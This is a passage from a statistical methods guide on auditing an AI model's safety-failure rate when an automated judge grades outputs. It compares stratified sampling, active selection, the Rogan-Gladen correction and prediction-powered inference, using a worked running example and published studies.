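A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so sampling equal numbers from each band was much worse than not grouping the answers. Most answers fell into one or two bands, but equal allocation put most of the labels in the other bands. Proportional allocation did almost as well as the ideal. It also gives the tightest guaranteed error bound the team could derive without knowing anything about the accuracy in each band.

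That result does not hold for rare failures. In the running case with three groups, proportional allocation would take 10 flagged, 40 suspicious and 450 other outputs, with a standard error of 0.50. Taking equal numbers from each group would give 0.35. The order reverses because the labels vary much more in some groups than in others, with S ten times as high for flagged outputs as for the 9,000 others.

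Choi and colleagues also describe an adaptive version, in which the first results determine where the remaining labels go:

1. The auditor re-grades ten random outputs from each group.
2. The auditor estimates each group's failure rate as (unsafe outputs + 0.5) / (re-graded outputs + 1), so that a group with no failures so far doesn't get an estimate of zero.
3. The auditor divides the remaining labels in proportion to the number of outputs left in each group, multiplied by its estimated S.
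4. The estimated number of unsafe outputs in a group is the number found in the pilot plus the number of outputs left after it multiplied by the unsafe share in the second sample.

The last step keeps the two samples separate because the pilot results influenced the size of the second sample, so simply pooling the two could bias the estimate.

However, ten outputs from each group give little information about a rare failure. In the running case, a typical pilot would find seven unsafe outputs in the flagged group, one in the suspicious group and none in the rest. The added half would then put the failure rate of the largest group at 4.5%, more than 20 times its true value, and the auditor would re-grade about 29 flagged, 67 suspicious and 404 other outputs. The standard error would be about 0.41, compared with 0.33 for an auditor who guessed failure rates of 50%, 5% and 0.5%, all wrong by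 a wide margin. With a budget of this size, it therefore makes more sense to fix the split in advance from earlier validation data or plain judgement. This also gives the developer less to argue about.

### Selecting outputs one by one

Some methods give every output its own chance of selection, π. The Horvitz-Thompson formula then estimates the failure rate as:

estimated rate = (1 / N) × sum of y / π over the re-graded outputs

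Here y is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. An output with a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 outputs if the auditor selects it. The estimate is correct on average as long as every output has some chance of selection. The stratified estimate is the special case where π is n_h / N_h for every output in group h. Yang and colleagues used the same weighting when they reviewed a checker that flagged three of 168 responses.

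Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best chances for combining a cheap rater, such as a judge, with an expensive one. With a fixed list of outputs, the procedure comes down to this:

1. The judge scores every output, ideally with a probability g that it is unsafe.
2. The program estimates the expected squared error of each score. If the probabilities are accurate, this is g × (1 − g), which is highest for scores near one-half.
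3. It sets each output's chance of selection in proportion to the square root of that error, with a maximum of 1.
4. It selects outputs at random with those chances, and people label them.
5. For each re-graded output, it divides the difference between the label and the judge's score by π. The estimate is the sum of all the judge's scores and these corrections, divided by the number of outputs.

If the auditor in the running case knew only the judge's verdicts and how often each kind of verdict was wrong, the rule would select about 50 flagged and 450 unflagged outputs, nearly the same as Neyman's split. The total selected is random and would typically be about 20 above or below 500, so an auditor with a firm limit of 500 should aim for slightly fewer.

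The team tested the method on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Active selection needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required to estimate GPT-4's win rate to within about five percentage points. However, the expensive ratings came from another language model rather than people. Much of the saving also came from combining the two raters. Active selection was only slightly better than random selection where the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little between items. When the team had no similar data for setting each item's chance of selection, they labelled all of the first 200 items, and the advantage shrank. An auditor with a budget of 500 labels would use 40% of it on those 200 items.

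Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, return to groups, and use a smaller model to form them:

1. The smaller model answers every question ten times, and the program measures how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. Questions with identical answers form one group, and the program divides the others into four groups of equal size by how much the answers differ.
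3. The program calculates how consistent the answers are in each group and uses this in place of the unknown failure rate in Neyman's formula. It also adds a constant, 0.75, to S.
4. People label a random sample from each group, and the stratified formula gives the estimate.

On four tests with known answers, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. On the test the team analysed most closely, the method's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 82.8% for the ideal split.

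The constant ensures that questions the smaller model finds easy still get labels. It is large relative to S, which can't exceed 0.5, so the most uncertain questions are at most 1.7 times as likely to be selected as the easiest. That suits tests on which errors are common, but an auditor of rare failures would need a much smaller constant. In the running case, adding 0.75 would change the split to about 15, 51 and 434 and raise the standard error from 0.31 to 0.44.

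### When the guiding score is wrong

A misleading score does not bias any of these estimates as long as the auditor uses the true chances of selection, but it does make them less precise, sometimes much less. Suppose an unsafe output looks so harmless that its chance of selection is one in 1,000. In nearly every audit, the auditor will not select it and the estimate will be slightly too low, but in about one audit in 1,000 it will be selected, count as 1,000 outputs and add ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

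Liu and colleagues found this problem in an established active testing method that weights each item separately. In their tests, the method did no better than random sampling, even with a better measure of uncertainty. The smaller model was often confident on questions that were hard for the tested model, and the few such questions in the sample received very large weights.

Sampling by group limits how much a bad second signal can hurt the estimate. If the auditor uses the 62, 164 and 274 split, but the second signal is worthless and all the unflagged outputs have the same 1% failure rate, the standard error would be 0.54. That is worse than the 0.46 from ignoring the signal, but better than the 0.66 from a simple random sample, because the judge's own flags remain informative.

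Another safeguard is to mix targeted selection with random selection. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, first show the danger. On survey data about a presidential candidate, a poorly trained model's uncertainty scores made active selection less precise than random selection. Their remedy is a sliding scale between the two:

mixed chance = (1 − ρ) × targeted chance + ρ × random chance

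Selection ranges from fully targeted at ρ = 0 to fully random at ρ = 1. The program chooses the ρ with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for error in its estimates of the model's errors, and moves towards random selection when those estimates are poor. In experiments on survey, census and text data, this approach was essentially never worse than either pure method and was sometimes better than both. The preferred version for everyday use combines the selection probabilities by multiplying instead of adding.

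The additive version also limits how much any single label can add to the failure rate, which an auditor may value more. With ρ = 0.5 and 500 labels, every output has at least a 2.5% chance of selection, so each counts as at most 40 outputs and each label adds at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Which signals to use

A useful signal moves unsafe outputs out of the large unflagged group. It doesn't need to be right about any particular output.

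**Disagreement between graders** is the best-supported criterion for choosing which outputs to re-grade. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the graders disagreed on only a few responses, but those included most of the harmful ones.

Re-grading only the outputs on which two graders disagree is enough to choose between them, since the outputs on which they agree can't change which is better. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, studied a similar choice. Four language models reviewed one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and an auditor had to find a way of using the reviews that was within one percentage point of the best. When the auditor revealed the correct answers in random order, it took 599 of 700 on average. Starting with disagreements, but otherwise keeping the order random, reduced this to 250, and a method that targeted the most informative ones reduced it to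 223.

But re-grading only the disagreements misses cases where both graders make the same error. Bui and Mai also compared two ways of producing reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave different figures in only five of 48 reports, and checking those five showed that the methods were equally accurate, because both were wrong in all five. When Bui and Mai recalculated the other 43 reports, they found that 35 were wrong in the same way under both methods.

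**A second judge** helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose the second judge considered earlier, which has the same sensitivity as the first, also flags about 60 safe outputs that the first judge passed. Treating the outputs it flags as the suspicious group would reduce the standard error from 0.46 to about 0.33 if the two judges' errors were independent, but only to about 0.42 with the correlation of 0.60 that Hossain and colleagues measured. A lenient cut-off that marks more outputs as suspicious could work better than a second strict verdict.

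A judge's confidence is easy to obtain, but it does not reveal the outputs on which the judge is confidently wrong. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on questions with images were overconfident on average. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Overconfidence does not invalidate a stratified audit, which uses confidence only to sort outputs into groups, but it would be a serious problem for an auditor who re-graded only the low-confidence verdicts.

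*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for continuous monitoring. To limit the share of errors that nobody reviews, people check every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it, and the threshold rises or falls depending on the errors they find. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, as the paper acknowledges. The gap between the actual share and the target can be as large as (1 / step size + 1 / spot-check rate) / number of errors. The judge in the running case makes 158 errors, so with a 2% spot-check rate the second term alone allows a gap of 50 / 158, or 32 percentage points.

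*AURA* (2026) uses labels as they come in to learn which of a judge's verdicts to trust, and sends selected verdicts to people. It made the final verdicts more accurate with far fewer human labels than standard methods needed. The paper notes that reliable verdicts are harder to tell from unreliable ones when people disagree about what makes an answer good, as they often do about safety.

Selecting outputs by **topic** is useful when the auditor already knows where the judge is weak. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, concentrated its human audit on the answers that are hardest to judge, such as long legal or financial answers and partly correct ones. The audit was meant to test whether recurring judge errors could change the benchmark's conclusions. A safety audit might similarly concentrate on low-resource languages, fiction, or replies that begin with a refusal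 and then help anyway.

**Severity** is different because it concerns how harmful a miss would be, not how likely it is. An auditor may want to read every output about biological weapons even if the judge is probably right about all of them. If there were 100 such outputs, reading them all would leave 400 labels for the rest, and the standard error of the three-group design would rise from 0.31 to about 0.35. That loss of precision seems acceptable.

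### A worked design: 240 outputs from 1,440

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in unusual detail how they chose outputs for human review in *EVOCOWORK*, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. They had 1,440 scored outputs, from six combinations of model and software on 240 tasks, and people could rate 240 of these outputs.

They sampled 60 outputs for each of four types of work (presentations, documents, spreadsheets and tasks that combine several of these), 15 at each of four difficulty levels. Within each of the 16 cells, one for each pairing of type and difficulty, they sorted the outputs into four bands by automatic score: exactly zero, above zero to 33, above 33 to 67, and above 67 to 100. They took at least two outputs from every non-empty band and filled the remaining places in proportion to the number of outputs in each band. They took no more than two outputs from any task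 and balanced the software combinations as evenly as each cell allowed.

Several of these choices suit a safety audit. Outputs with a score of zero stayed on the list, including those where the agent had delivered nothing, because a grading error matters most there. The limit of two per task prevented a few prompts from dominating the sample, and the minimum of two per band ensured that the review covered rare scores. Raters didn't see the automatic scores or know which system had produced an output, and file names didn't reveal the system.

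In the sample, the judges' scores differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 points out of 100 on spreadsheets and 9.6 on presentations. Estimating these averages for all 1,440 outputs would require weights, because the sample overrepresents easy tasks and score bands with few outputs. Easy tasks make up a quarter of the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark. As an example of the score bands, suppose a cell had 72 outputs, two scoring zero and 70 scoring above 67. The sample would include both zeros but only 13 of the others, so each of those 13 should count 5.4 times as much as a zero.

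The limit per task and the balancing also change each output's selection probability in ways that are hard to calculate. An auditor can run the sampling program several thousand times with different seeds and count how often it selects each output. Those frequencies are good estimates of the selection probabilities in the Horvitz-Thompson formula. Any output that the rules can never select will have a frequency of zero.

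### A default split

For an audit like the running case, a reasonable default is to spend 60% of the budget on a random core and 40% on targeted outputs:

1. Before anyone sees a reference label, the auditor fixes the signals, the groups and the number of outputs to take from each.
2. The auditor puts any outputs that someone must read regardless, for example because of their severity, in a separate group and re-grades all of them. Each of these counts once.
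3. The sampling program draws 300 outputs at random from the rest of the list.
4. It then draws another 200 from the suspicious and flagged outputs that it has not yet selected, about 140 and 60 respectively.
5. Raters label all 500 in a mixed order, without knowing which part of the sample or which group an output came from.
6. The auditor calculates the failure rate with the stratified formula, counting core and targeted outputs from the same group together.

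If the separate group is empty, the core will contain about six flagged outputs, 24 suspicious ones and 270 others. Adding the targeted part brings the totals to 66, 164 and 270, which is almost exactly Neyman's split and gives a standard error of 0.31. If the second signal is worthless, the standard error will be about 0.55, still lower than a simple random sample of 500 would give.

The core's 300 outputs also give an estimate on their own, with a standard error of 0.87 points. This estimate doesn't depend on anyone's choice of signal, so a developer who objects to the targeting can check whether it is compatible with the targeted estimate. The core is the only part of the sample that could reveal a kind of failure that neither the judge nor the second signal detects.

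The split should depend on the quality of the signals. Without a useful second signal, nearly all the labels should go to the core, which would have about 465 random outputs, leaving 35 labels for extra flagged ones. A developer who wants a list of failures to fix more than a precise rate can enlarge the targeted part, but each label moved out of the core raises the upper limit on the failures that could remain undetected among the outputs that look safe.

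## Correcting a reported rate with re-graded outputs

The auditor in the running case has the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 outputs and reference labels for 500 of them. The labels alone would typically give a failure rate of 2.4%, with an interval from 1.4% to 4.1%. Using the verdicts as well can narrow or widen that interval, depending on the method. One method estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to correct the reported rate. Another takes a random sample, subtracts the judge's failure rate from the reference failure rate, and adds the difference to the reported rate.

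### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the first approach in 1978, for medical screening tests. It starts from the relation given at the beginning:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported rate − (1 − specificity) = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing by the bracket, which is Youden's J, gives the correction:

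true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the exact error rates from the table, this is (0.0200 − 0.0061) / 0.582 = 2.38%, which is the true rate.

No auditor knows the exact error rates, though, and the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. The next table keeps sensitivity at 58.8% and changes only the specificity the auditor enters.

| Specificity entered | Corrected failure rate |
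|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4% |
| 99.4% (correct) | 2.4% |
| 99.0% | 1.7% |
| 98.5% | 0.9% |
| 98.0% | 0% |
| 97.5% | −0.9% |

At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would account for a reported rate of 2.0%, so the formula gives a corrected rate of zero. At any lower specificity, it gives a negative rate. A random sample of 500 can't rule out most of these values. It would typically contain three false alarms among 488 safe outputs, which is consistent with a specificity from 98.2% to 99.9%, and so with corrected rates from about 0.4% to 3.2%.

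Errors in sensitivity matter much less here than errors in the false alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio of their effects as the ratio of unsafe to safe outputs, which is 1 to 41 in the running case. Overstating sensitivity by one percentage point lowers the corrected rate by only 0.04 points, while overstating the false alarm rate by one point lowers it by about 1.7 points.

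Corrected rates can be negative in practice. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four language models recommended items that were not in a shop's or service's catalogue. A judge model decided whether each title was in the catalogue, and a person checked 201 of its decisions. On a film catalogue, the share of invented titles, based on the judge's decisions, ranged from 0.6% to 2.7% across the four models. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

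The published figures imply that the judge made one error on the 43 film titles in the human sample, a false alarm on one of the 40 real titles. The estimated false alarm rate is therefore 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four reported rates, so a single label was enough to make those three rates negative after correction. Ravikumar instead attributed the negative rates to the sample containing only three invented titles, and kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

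### An interval for the corrected rate

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction and supply an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the reported rate. With unsafe as the positive class, the standard error is:

√[r(1 − r)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J

Here r is the reported rate, θ is the corrected rate, N is the number of outputs the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs in the calibration set (the outputs that have both a verdict and a reference label). Having the judge grade more outputs shrinks only the first of the three terms.

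To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration set, add about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the list, and move the centre of the interval slightly. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. But those simulations used 100 calibration outputs from each class, and a random sample in the running case would contain only about 12 unsafe outputs.

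Suppose that in a typical sample of 500 outputs, the judge correctly flags seven unsafe ones, misses five and wrongly flags three safe ones. The interval for the corrected rate then runs from 0.6% to 4.2%. This is wider than the interval from the labels alone, so the auditor would have done better to ignore the judge.

The correction wastes information when the calibration set is a random sample of the audited outputs. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, but they are also direct evidence about the failure rate, since 12 of the 500 outputs were unsafe.

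### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Code each unsafe label or verdict as 1 and each safe one as 0. Then:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the full list + average of (reference label − judge's verdict) in a random sample

Each miss in the sample adds +1 to the average, each false alarm adds −1, and each output the judge graded correctly adds 0. A typical sample of 500 has five misses and three false alarms, so the correction is (5 − 3) / 500 = +0.4 percentage points, which raises the reported rate of 2.0% to an estimated 2.4%.

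The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. In a random sample, the expected share of outputs labelled unsafe equals the true rate, and the expected share flagged by the judge equals the judge's rate on the full list. The expected correction is therefore the true rate minus the judge's rate, and adding it to the judge's rate gives the true rate. If the judge flagged nothing, its rate would be 0% and the correction would be the share of unsafe outputs in the sample, about +2.4 points. If it flagged everything, its rate would be 100% and the correction about −97.6 points, giving the same estimate.

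A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The variance is approximately:

[share of outputs on which label and verdict differ − (true rate − reported rate)²] / number of labels

For the judge in the running case, which misgrades 1.58% of outputs, this gives a standard error of 0.55 percentage points after the finite-population correction, compared with 0.66 from the labels alone. If the judge flagged outputs by tossing a coin, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, so the estimate would still be correct on average but much less precise than one that ignored the judge.

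### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

PPI++ is a refinement that avoids this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimated rate = share of the sample that is unsafe + λ × (share of the list that is flagged − share of the sample that is flagged)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The formula corrects for an unrepresentative sample. The judge flags 2% of the list, so a sample of 500 should contain about ten flagged outputs. If it contains 15, it probably has too many unsafe outputs as well, so the formula lowers the estimate.

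With yes-or-no verdicts on a fixed list, the best λ is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe minus the share of unflagged outputs that are unsafe. In the running case, this is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69. If the sample has 15 flagged outputs, its flagged share is one percentage point too high, so the correction lowers the estimate by 0.69 points. If the judge flips a coin, flagged and unflagged outputs have the same failure rate, so the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

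The auditor has to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds uncertainty. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that this added uncertainty can be substantial when there are few labels. In the running case, the auditor would estimate precision from about ten flagged outputs.

### When outputs had different chances of selection

PPI and PPI++, as written above, assume that every output had the same chance of selection. Many audits deliberately re-grade more of the flagged outputs. A doubly robust estimator allows for this by dividing each correction by the output's chance of selection, π:

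estimated rate = (1 / N) × [sum of predictions for all outputs + sum of (label − prediction) / π over the re-graded outputs]

The prediction can be the judge's verdict or a probability based on it. The active-selection method of Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, described earlier, ends with the same calculation.

In the earlier sample of 100 flagged and 400 unflagged outputs, the raters would find about 30 false alarms and four misses. Using the same weights as before, the auditor starts from the judge's 200 flags, subtracts 30 × 2 = 60 for the false alarms and adds 4 × 24.5 = 98 for the misses, which gives 238 unsafe outputs, or 2.38%. Ordinary PPI on the same sample would ignore the weights and give 2.0% + (4 − 30) / 500 = −3.2%.

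The name "doubly robust" comes from studies with missing data, in which researchers often have to guess why values are missing. A doubly robust estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. Kim points out that the investigator sets the selection chances in a planned evaluation and therefore knows them, so the estimate remains valid even if the judge's predictions are wrong. This guarantee is lost if raters skip difficult outputs or if the developer chooses which outputs to send them.

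*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in large samples, the estimate is most precise when the prediction for each output is the probability that it is unsafe given its verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, that means predicting about 70% for every flagged output and 1% for every unflagged one, which gives the same precision as PPI++ with the best λ.

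The next table compares the methods when the auditor re-grades a simple random sample of 500.

| Method | Standard error in the running case | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.81 points | The judge's error rates are the same on calibration and audited outputs |
| Human labels alone | 0.66 points | The sample is random |
| PPI | 0.55 points | The sample is random |
| PPI++ or doubly robust | 0.51 points | The sample is random |

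Splitting the list by the judge's verdict before sampling gave 0.46, slightly better than any of these. After that split, PPI adds nothing, because every output in a group has the same verdict, so the verdict can't explain differences within the group. If the judge also gives scores, those could still help. Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which human ratings did not rise linearly with the judge's scores. Estimating the average human rating separately for each score gave narrower intervals than assuming a linear relationship.

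The method for calculating a confidence interval should be chosen carefully when failures are rare, because a typical sample contains only eight disagreements between the judge and the raters. The PPI++ estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 1.4% to 3.4%. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it above zero and here gives about 1.6% to 3.6%. They tested this method only for true rates between 10% and 90%, so an auditor working with rates near 2% should simulate the planned design before relying on the method. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate in a pass-or-fail test.

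Shen and colleagues offer a compromise between the two approaches. Their method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that best fit all the data, but restricts the last two to ranges estimated from the human labels. On a set of responses from Alpaca-7B, an older model, this reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. However, the method introduces a small bias, and the paper's theory does not cover using the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the model. A developer tracking progress may reasonably accept these drawbacks for a smaller error, but in an audit that the developer may contest, a method whose validity follows from random sampling is easier to defend.

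### Rogan-Gladen or PPI

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can stay valid when the calibration outputs come from a different source than the audited ones. Teams often build a calibration set in advance to study a judge's errors, and may include far more failures than the judge will grade in use.

Suppose the developer in the running case has an old calibration set of 250 unsafe and 250 safe outputs, on which the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as on the new list. The judge would miss about 103 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flag one or two of the safe ones. Rogan-Gladen uses only the two error rates and still gives 2.4%. PPI adds the average difference between the correct labels and the judge's labels on the calibration set, about 20 percentage points, and gives 22%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where only Rogan-Gladen remained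 unbiased when a model's true accuracy was 50% on the test set but varied from 25% to 75% on the calibration set.

Chen and colleagues assume instead that the calibration set is a random subset of the audited outputs. They prove that, under this assumption, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. In their simulations, Rogan-Gladen intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those from the best methods.

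They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the comparisons served as the calibration set. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

- 27 to 30 percentage points with PPI++ and the other efficient methods;
- 35 to 44 points with PPI;
- 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen.

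Even the best of these results gives little reason to use the judges. The calibration sets contained only 41 to 49 human choices, but those choices alone would give an interval about 25 points wide by the textbook formula. The judges were weak, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46, and using them seems not to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

The two papers' results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Rogan-Gladen allows the failure rate to change between the two sets but assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Nobody can guarantee that, and there is evidence against it. For example, the HarmBench judge missed between 2.6% and 44% of harmful responses across three studies. PPI assumes nothing about the judge, but the labels must come from the audited list with known chances of selection, which an auditor who controls the sampling can guarantee. PPI++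 or a stratified estimate is therefore the better default for an audit, and Rogan-Gladen is a fallback for when nobody can label any of the new outputs.

### Reusing one calibration set for several models

If a judge's error rates never changed, a developer who releases models often could measure them once and then use Rogan-Gladen to correct every later model's failure rate without new human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when these error rates change.

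The test compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, treating Qwen as the existing model and Gemma as its replacement.

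On biology questions, Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
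| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and made the wrong model look like the clear winner. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ used the same total number of human labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. Its estimate had the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval did not include the true value.

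The formula shows why sharing is risky. When two models share one set of error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the correction reduces to:

estimated difference = difference in flagged rates / J

Any difference in how the judge treats the two models directly affects the flagged rates, and dividing by J magnifies the effect. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has the same problem when it uses another model's labels. To be correct on average, it must set λ to 1/J, which makes its formula identical to Rogan-Gladen. In the running case, λ would be 1.72 instead of 0.69.

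A small change in specificity can reverse a comparison when failures are rare. Suppose a new version of the model in the running case halves the true failure rate to 1.19%, but its safe outputs discuss dangers more openly, so the judge wrongly flags 1.4% of them instead of 0.6%. The judge would flag 2.1% of the new outputs. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 2.5%, which makes the safer version look slightly worse than the old one. Checking the judge on 500 of the new outputs might not reveal the problem, because the expected number of false alarms would rise only from about three to about seven.

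Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model (interval 3.0 to 15.6).

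### How many human labels a judge can save

Kim's variance formula shows how many labels a judge can save when the auditor combines its verdicts with a random sample. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge grades, and R² the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. The number of labels needed with the judge is:

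n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

In Kim's example, an investigator needs the precision of 200 human ratings and the judge has an R² of 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. If it grades only about 400, the investigator needs just over 90. As the judge grades more outputs, the number of human ratings needed falls toward a minimum of n* × (1 − R²). Here n* is 200, so the minimum is 60.

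For yes-or-no labels, Shen and colleagues give the squared correlation in terms of J, the true failure rate θ and the reported rate r:

R² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [r(1 − r)]

In the running case, R² is 0.40, so a judge that agrees with the reference labels on 98.4% of outputs can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 40%. With the judge, about 305 labels would give the same precision as 500 without it, and 500 would give the precision of about 810.

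The saving depends on the failure rate, and raw agreement predicts the saving poorly. The figures below all assume the same judge with the same error rates.

| True failure rate | Raw agreement | Largest possible saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 19% |
| 2.38% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 51% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 41% |

When failures are very rare, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a developer with a very safe model will save few human labels even if the judge almost always agrees with people.

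To plan a sample this way, the auditor needs an estimate of R², and Kim warns that a pilot study can overstate it. In the running case, a typical pilot of 500 outputs would give an estimate of about 0.40. The estimate would be 0.55 if the judge had caught two more of the 12 unsafe outputs, and 0.25 if it had caught two fewer. An auditor who relied on the 0.55 estimate would collect about 230 labels, expecting the precision of 500 labels but getting that of about 380. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R².

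### Evidence that many judges save nothing

With Rogan-Gladen, using a judge can require more labels than ignoring it. Choi and colleagues calculated the ratio of the labels needed for direct random auditing to the labels needed to calibrate a judge for the same precision:

label ratio = θ(1 − θ) × J² / [θ × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) + (1 − θ) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))]²

A ratio above 1 favours the judge. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of a tested model and a judge. Only six pairs had a ratio above 1. No pair did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

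A highly accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio was 0.25, meaning that calibrating the judge would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. The best ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

Even these figures overstate the judge's value, because they assume that it grades an unlimited number of outputs and that the auditor can obtain the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration without labelling any others. In the running case, the ratio is 1.02, so the saving would be about 2%. The ideal mix for 500 labels would include about 67 unsafe outputs, and the auditor would have to label about 2,800 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

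Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge that correctly grades 90% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe ones improves on human labels only when the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true failure rate of 2.38%, the judge would have to grade 97.8% of each correctly.

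These results apply to Rogan-Gladen but not to PPI++, whose estimate in large samples is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the running case, the same 500 human labels and the same judge verdicts give a standard error of 0.81 or 0.51 depending on the formula, so the choice of method matters as much as the choice of judge.

Choi and colleagues also included the cost of running the judge. For the six favourable pairs, using the judge was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. An outside auditor can usually leave out the judge's running cost because the developer has already paid for the verdicts.

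### When to skip the judge

An auditor should estimate the failure rate from human labels alone if using the judge would only slightly reduce the number of labels needed. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 500 labels combined with the running case's judge would give about the same precision as 525 labels alone, which hardly justifies a more complicated calculation that the developer could dispute. The auditor should also use human labels alone when there are only a few dozen, as in the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, because estimating the judge's weight could lose more precision than the judge adds.

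If the only available error rates come from another model or an older test, labeling a fresh random sample is better than applying them. When that is impossible, the auditor can still publish a Rogan-Gladen estimate, but should show how it changes across the plausible range of specificity. In the running example, this would show that the correction can't distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 3.2%.

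Leaving the judge out of the calculation doesn't mean discarding its verdicts, which can still guide the choice of outputs to re-grade.

The auditor should choose the estimator before seeing any reference labels, because the methods can give different answers on the same sample and an auditor who calculated them all first could pick the most convenient result. For instance, if the 500 outputs contained no false alarms, Rogan-Gladen would give about 3.4% and the human labels alone would give about 2.4%. Fiedler recommends that a report name the estimator, state which model's outputs the calibration labels came from, and give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals. Publishing the estimate from human labels alone beside the corrected one would also show readers how much the result depends on the judge.

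## Deciding whether the claim stands

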